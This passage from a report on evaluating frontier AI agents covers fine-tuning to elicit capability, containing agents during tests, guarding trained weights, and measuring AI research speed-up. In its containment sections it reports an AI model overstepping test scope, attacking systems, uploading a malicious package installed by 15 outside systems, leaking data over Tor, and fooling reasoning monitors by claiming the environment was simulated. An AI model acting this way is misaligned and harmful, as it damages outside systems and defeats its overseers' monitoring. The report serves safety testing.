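Faulty tasks add to the danger. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards solutions that overstep the limits, though some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. Before training, the tester should confirm that every task is solvable by the intended route.

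### Containing the agent

Telling an agent to stay inside the test is not enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. AISI (2026) concluded in October that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

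Network isolation is the most important barrier. Anthropic has described four other incidents, in which its models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. A tester should therefore check from inside the environment that outside addresses are unreachable, and repeat the check whenever the setup changes.

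Self-replication tasks require the agent to rent a machine, which the tester can simulate without the internet by building an imitation of a cloud provider on an isolated network, with local copies of the software the agent may try to install. The agent can practice copying a small public model rather than its own weights, so an escaped copy would do little harm. If the final test has to use a real provider, the account should have a low spending limit and access only to the addresses the task needs.

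A monitor should watch the runs as they happen and be able to block actions. AISI discovered its incident only when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. The monitor should also judge the agent's actions independently of the reasons it gives. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and these missed the Mythos 5 upload because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. New live monitors caught the behavior reliably.

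A model trained for AI research needs graphics cards and permission to train other models, so the tester should limit its computing power and keep the models it produces out of ordinary use until someone has examined them. A rival company would also want to steal this version most, because it could speed up the rival's work immediately.

### Restricting the weights and publishing the result

The trained weights need at least as much protection as the original weights. With a closed model, the simplest arrangement is that the developer keeps the trained copy and the tester's access ends with the assessment. Outside testers may also have to meet conditions before they start. Anthropic, for example, now sets requirements for partners who run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

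With an open-weight model, the tester may have trained only a small set of added parameters, often less than 1% of the total. For gpt-oss-120b, 1% of the parameters at two bytes each is about 2.3 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Anyone can download the rest of the model, so a thief needs only that file. The tester should encrypt it, record who uses it, and delete it once others have checked the result.

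Deleting the weights achieves little if the training data remains available. The successful trajectories are the most expensive part for an attacker to reproduce, so they need the same protection as the weights. If they were published, developers could also train on them, deliberately or by accident, which would spoil the tasks for later assessments.

Keeping a trained model secret prevents outsiders from reproducing the results and checking them. Researchers who study hidden ability often release their models. Jang and colleagues, for example, published the weights and code for models that hold back on biology and AI research tasks. Those models perform worse than the originals on those tasks, so releasing them gives an attacker little. But a model trained to replicate itself is better at replication than the original, and releasing it would save attackers the whole cost of the training.

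A tester can still publish the scores before and after training, the number and general type of examples, the training method, the cost, and the results of the four checks. A second team with approved access can verify the rest. The number of examples needs the most care, because if 20 are enough to make a model dangerous, attackers will learn from that number how little they need to spend. The developer of a closed model can tighten its fine-tuning service before publication, but the developer of an open-weight model can't. For an open-weight model, the tester should therefore first warn the developer and the relevant government institute, and give defenders time to prepare.

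## What can stand in for fine-tuning

Many testers can't train the model they are assessing, because the developer refuses or they have nowhere safe to store the trained model. They can still estimate part of what training would add by correcting the score for trivial failures, giving the model more computation, or allowing a safety margin. The developer can help by supplying the strongest version of the model and stating in writing what it has tried. For AI research, an assessor inside the company can measure how much faster the work is going instead of relying on test scores.

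### Sorting the failures

METR's 2024 guidelines classify failures that seem easy to fix as spurious. These failures have little to do with the model's ability. For example, the scaffold may have cut off the end of the instructions, or the agent may have submitted its answer unchecked with most of its token budget unused. The guidelines distinguish these from real failures, which have no obvious fix, and from tradeoffs, where a fix for one task might cause trouble on others.

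Testers may repair spurious failures even on the final test. They can remove the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake by hand and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures on the final test still count as failures. For tradeoffs, testers can either repair them like spurious failures, or try to fix them on the development tasks and accept whatever failures remain.

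Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, of which 40 succeed, 15 fail for spurious reasons and 45 fail for real ones. If a share $q$ of the repaired runs succeed, then

$$\text{corrected score} = 40\% + 15\% \times q$$

The corrected score is 40% if every repaired run still fails for some other reason, and 55% if they all succeed. If the repaired runs succeed at the same rate as the 85 runs that had no spurious failure, about 47%, the corrected score is also about 47%.

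Counting all 15 as successes without rerunning them gives the top of the range, which is a cautious estimate but often too high. If an agent stopped at the third of thirty steps to ask for permission, the run gives no evidence about whether it could do the other 27. It makes sense to count a run as a success only if the spurious failure came at the very end, after the agent had done nearly all of the task, as when it found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format. Other runs should be rerun or continued.

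The correction can be large. Raising the success rate from 40% to 55% increases the log-odds of success by 0.61. If the log-odds fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, that increase doubles the time horizon. Cursor's training of Kimi K2.5 produced a gain of about the same size on Terminal-Bench.

The result depends heavily on the judgment of the person reading the runs. METR's tests for a spurious habit include whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and whether it recurs in the same direction, as when an agent always assumes that tasks are easier than they are. But the categories still overlap. METR lists giving up with plenty of budget left as spurious, and abandoning a particular approach too easily as a tradeoff. Many of the o1 runs that ended early could fit either description. If a second reader moved 10 of the 45 real failures in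 the example to the spurious group, the top of the range would rise to 65%, and the corresponding time horizon would be more than three times the uncorrected one.

A developer that wants a low score has a reason to classify failures as real. METR therefore suggests that a third party read the transcripts. Every failed run needs a written explanation, and if the same failure appeared on the development tasks, the reviewer checks that the evaluators dealt with it there. Evaluators could also have two people sort the runs independently and publish how often they disagreed, so that readers can judge how reliable the corrected score is.

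Sorting failures cannot show whether training would remove the "real" ones, because "real" means only that nobody sees an obvious fix. METR's procedure expects evaluators to try training or scaffolding against these failures on the development tasks before accepting them. A tester who can't train the model can only change the scaffold, so the 45 runs remain in doubt. Du and colleagues nearly doubled their agent's medal rate in machine-learning competitions, and someone patching its runs by hand probably could not have done the same. Sorting therefore accounts for the bad habits that light training would remove, but not for the skills that heavier training would add.

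### More computation at run time

Anyone with ordinary API access can let an agent run for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, AISI, June 2026) measured how much this raises scores. The study ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in the same scaffold. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the context grew too long, the model's summary of the earlier turns replaced them.

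The agents could also submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half the runs they learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half they learned only that the system had saved it. Each model made five runs per task under each condition.

The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above the usual published level. The last column gives that gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

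| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software problems | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
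| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam have a spread almost as large as the gains themselves. TerminalBench shows little gain only because its budget rose by little more than a third. McFadyen and colleagues found that all six models were still improving on it when they reached the budget limit. All ten models in a separate set of hacking challenges were also still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. A tester should therefore plot the score against the number of tokens on a logarithmic scale and check whether it is still rising at the end. If it is, the test hasn't measured the most the model can do even without training.

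Repeated submissions added between 6 and 17 points. These figures count a run as correct if any of its answers was right, even if the agent couldn't tell which. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the agent found out whether its answer was right and 9 when it didn't. How far this applies outside the test depends on the feedback available. An agent copying itself can check whether the new server responds, and one doing research can measure a running time, but the research agent has no comparable check on whether an idea is worth a month of work.

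Newer models usually did better at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. An assessment that keeps the same small budget every year may therefore underestimate capabilities by more with each new model.

McFadyen and colleagues did not train any models, so their results don't show directly whether computation can replace training. In principle, the two have different effects. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, at least one of 50 independent attempts will succeed 64% of the time, and a user with a reliable check can pick out the success. Reinforcement learning could raise the 2% itself, so an attacker would not need 50 attempts. The share of tasks that a model ever solves at a large budget is a rough guide to how many tasks would give reinforcement learning successes to learn from. The model could also learn from other people's solutions or from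 easier tasks, so this share is not an upper limit on what training could achieve.

More computation also keeps helping after training, as the guided search in *SWE-TRACE* did, so a larger budget complements fine-tuning and only partly replaces it. It is still worth trying first because it is cheap. Five runs on each of 100 tasks at 10 million tokens a run use 5 billion tokens. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, that costs about $25,000 before any saving from caching, or a tenth of the earlier estimate for supervised fine-tuning.

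### How large a safety margin

A tester who can't measure what training would add can assume a figure for it. If $h$ is the measured time horizon, $\theta$ the threshold and $M$ the factor by which training might lengthen the horizon, the model passes only if

$$h \times M < \theta$$

The margin has to cover further elicitation, scale and time, but METR leaves evaluators to work out its size. The natural evidence is how much fine-tuning improved a similar model. The table shows three such gains, all for models that already had a lot of agent training, and converts them into margins using two slopes per doubling of task length.

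| Training result | Change in log-odds | Margin at slope 0.6 | Margin at slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 on Terminal-Bench | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench | 1.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B on MLE-Bench Lite | 1.5 | 5.5 | 13 |

METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4 would suggest a margin of only 1.5, but METR did not train the acting model. If the attacker can train on the kind of task in the test, a margin of three to six is easier to defend. Self-replication may need a larger margin, since developers have trained their models less for it. None of these benchmarks measures time horizon, so the margins are unvalidated starting points for an argument.

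In the earlier example of a 40-hour threshold, multiplying the model's 5-hour score by a margin of 5.5 gives 27.5 hours, so the model passes. If the tester also allows for a factor of two in measurement error, the figure becomes 55 hours and the model fails. Margins are convenient while models are far below the threshold. When a model is close to the threshold, the tester has to either justify a smaller margin, which probably means doing the fine-tuning, or treat the model as having crossed it.

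A margin can also be checked later. METR recommends comparing the projected performance with what agents built on the model actually achieve. This is easiest for open-weight models, because other people publish tuned versions. By then the developer can no longer recall the weights, but it can use the comparison to correct the margin for the next release.

### The developer's strongest version

Many developers have versions of a model that customers never see, such as a helpful-only version or one tuned for the company's engineers. Testing these takes no new training. A helpful-only version removes refusals, which METR classes as spurious failures, but it may still hide ability, as Taylor and colleagues found. A version tuned for the company's engineers shows the effect of the developer's training for research work, but it probably reveals little about self-replication unless the developer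 has trained the model for that too.

The best version may differ by kind of task. METR lets evaluators run only a few versions if they explain why they expect those to do best, for example by citing scores on a relevant benchmark.

A newer unreleased model can also serve as a rough substitute for a fine-tuned older one. If the newer model fails every replication task, light training of its weaker predecessor is unlikely to produce an agent that passes them. This inference is weaker for heavy training in a narrow field, since Du and colleagues used such training to make a small model perform as well as much larger ones.

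Outside testers have had access to developers' internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from agents the companies use themselves. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over its report. Developers can grant this kind of access more easily than fine-tuning access because the tester doesn't change the model.

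### Signed statements

A developer can also sign the declaration METR asks of evaluators, which states that they know of no easy way to improve the model's score dramatically. The declaration is stronger evidence when it comes from the developer, because the developer knows what it has trained the model to do and what attempts to improve the model have failed. As a partial precedent, METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered about GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's capabilities were not misleading.

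However, a team that has tried nothing can truthfully sign such a statement. To be useful, the statement should list the methods the developer tried, what they cost, the best result, and any internal version that scored higher. It should also quantify its claim so that a second team could test it, for example by saying that a competent team with $500,000 and three months could not double the time horizon.

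Outside reviewers can catch problems that a developer's signed statement does not reveal. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate, but it agreed with the conclusion because later evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields.

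### Measuring the speed-up itself

When the concern is an AI developer using its own models to speed up AI research, an assessor can try to measure the speed-up directly. The obvious experiment compares people working with and without AI, but it has become hard to run. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust the data from the follow-up. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and they could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

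METR's November pilot with a fine-tuning script avoided the first problem by giving every participant a model. But it shows only how much better Fable 5 is than Opus 4.6 for this task, not how much faster people work with AI than without it.

Company records are another source of evidence. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models to that figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree.

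Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment that METR carried out inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

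The main measurement behind this was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but thought that other factors had mattered in late 2025.

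Anthropic's staff felt a much larger effect. In informal polls they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, as Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports. The two figures are compatible. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up would be

$$\frac{1}{0.45 + 0.55/12} \approx 2.0$$

The unchanged part might include waiting for training runs to finish, or deciding which experiment to try next.

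Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the earlier rate of progress, so it matters whether the acceleration is slightly below or slightly above a factor of two. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration of its research below two. The private version expressed less certainty, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the later assessment as meaning that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Fine-tuning one of the models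 would not have resolved the uncertainty, which was about how to measure the company's rate of progress.

METR's access was unusually deep, but it had limits. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and never asked to run the models itself. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and midway through, it dropped a planned check of how Anthropic's computing power was divided between safety and capabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence Anthropic redacted includes estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of bottlenecks. METR reports that Anthropic's reason was that such details could help other developers move faster. So readers can examine the benchmark trend, but have to rely on METR's account for much of the rest.

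### Whose risk the speed-up measures

A measured speed-up lessens the need for fine-tuning when the question is what a developer's own researchers can do now. They already use the company's best versions of its models on real work, with whatever training, prompts and tools the company has found useful, so the measurement includes the effect of all of these. An outside tester with $250,000 for fine-tuning is unlikely to find much that the company's engineers have missed.

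A company's rate of progress is a weaker guide to the near future, because a speed-up becomes visible only after people have used a model for a while. In its May review, METR asked Anthropic to report evidence that would give earlier warning. A fine-tuning experiment could provide some of that evidence. If a few weeks of training made a model much better at running experiments alone, Anthropic would know before its rate of progress changed.

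The measurement is much less useful for stolen weights, because a thief has different researchers, code and computing power. A thief with few graphics cards might gain less than Anthropic did, since its experiments would still have to wait for hardware. One with few skilled engineers might gain more by leaving most of the work to agents. Either could also train the model for its own projects, and Anthropic's records contain no evidence about how much that would add. An open-weight model has users all over the world, so an assessor has no single company's records to examine.

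A speed-up in research is also weak evidence about whether a model can self-replicate. Researchers don't ask a model to spread copies of itself in their work, so even complete access to a company's records wouldn't show whether it can.
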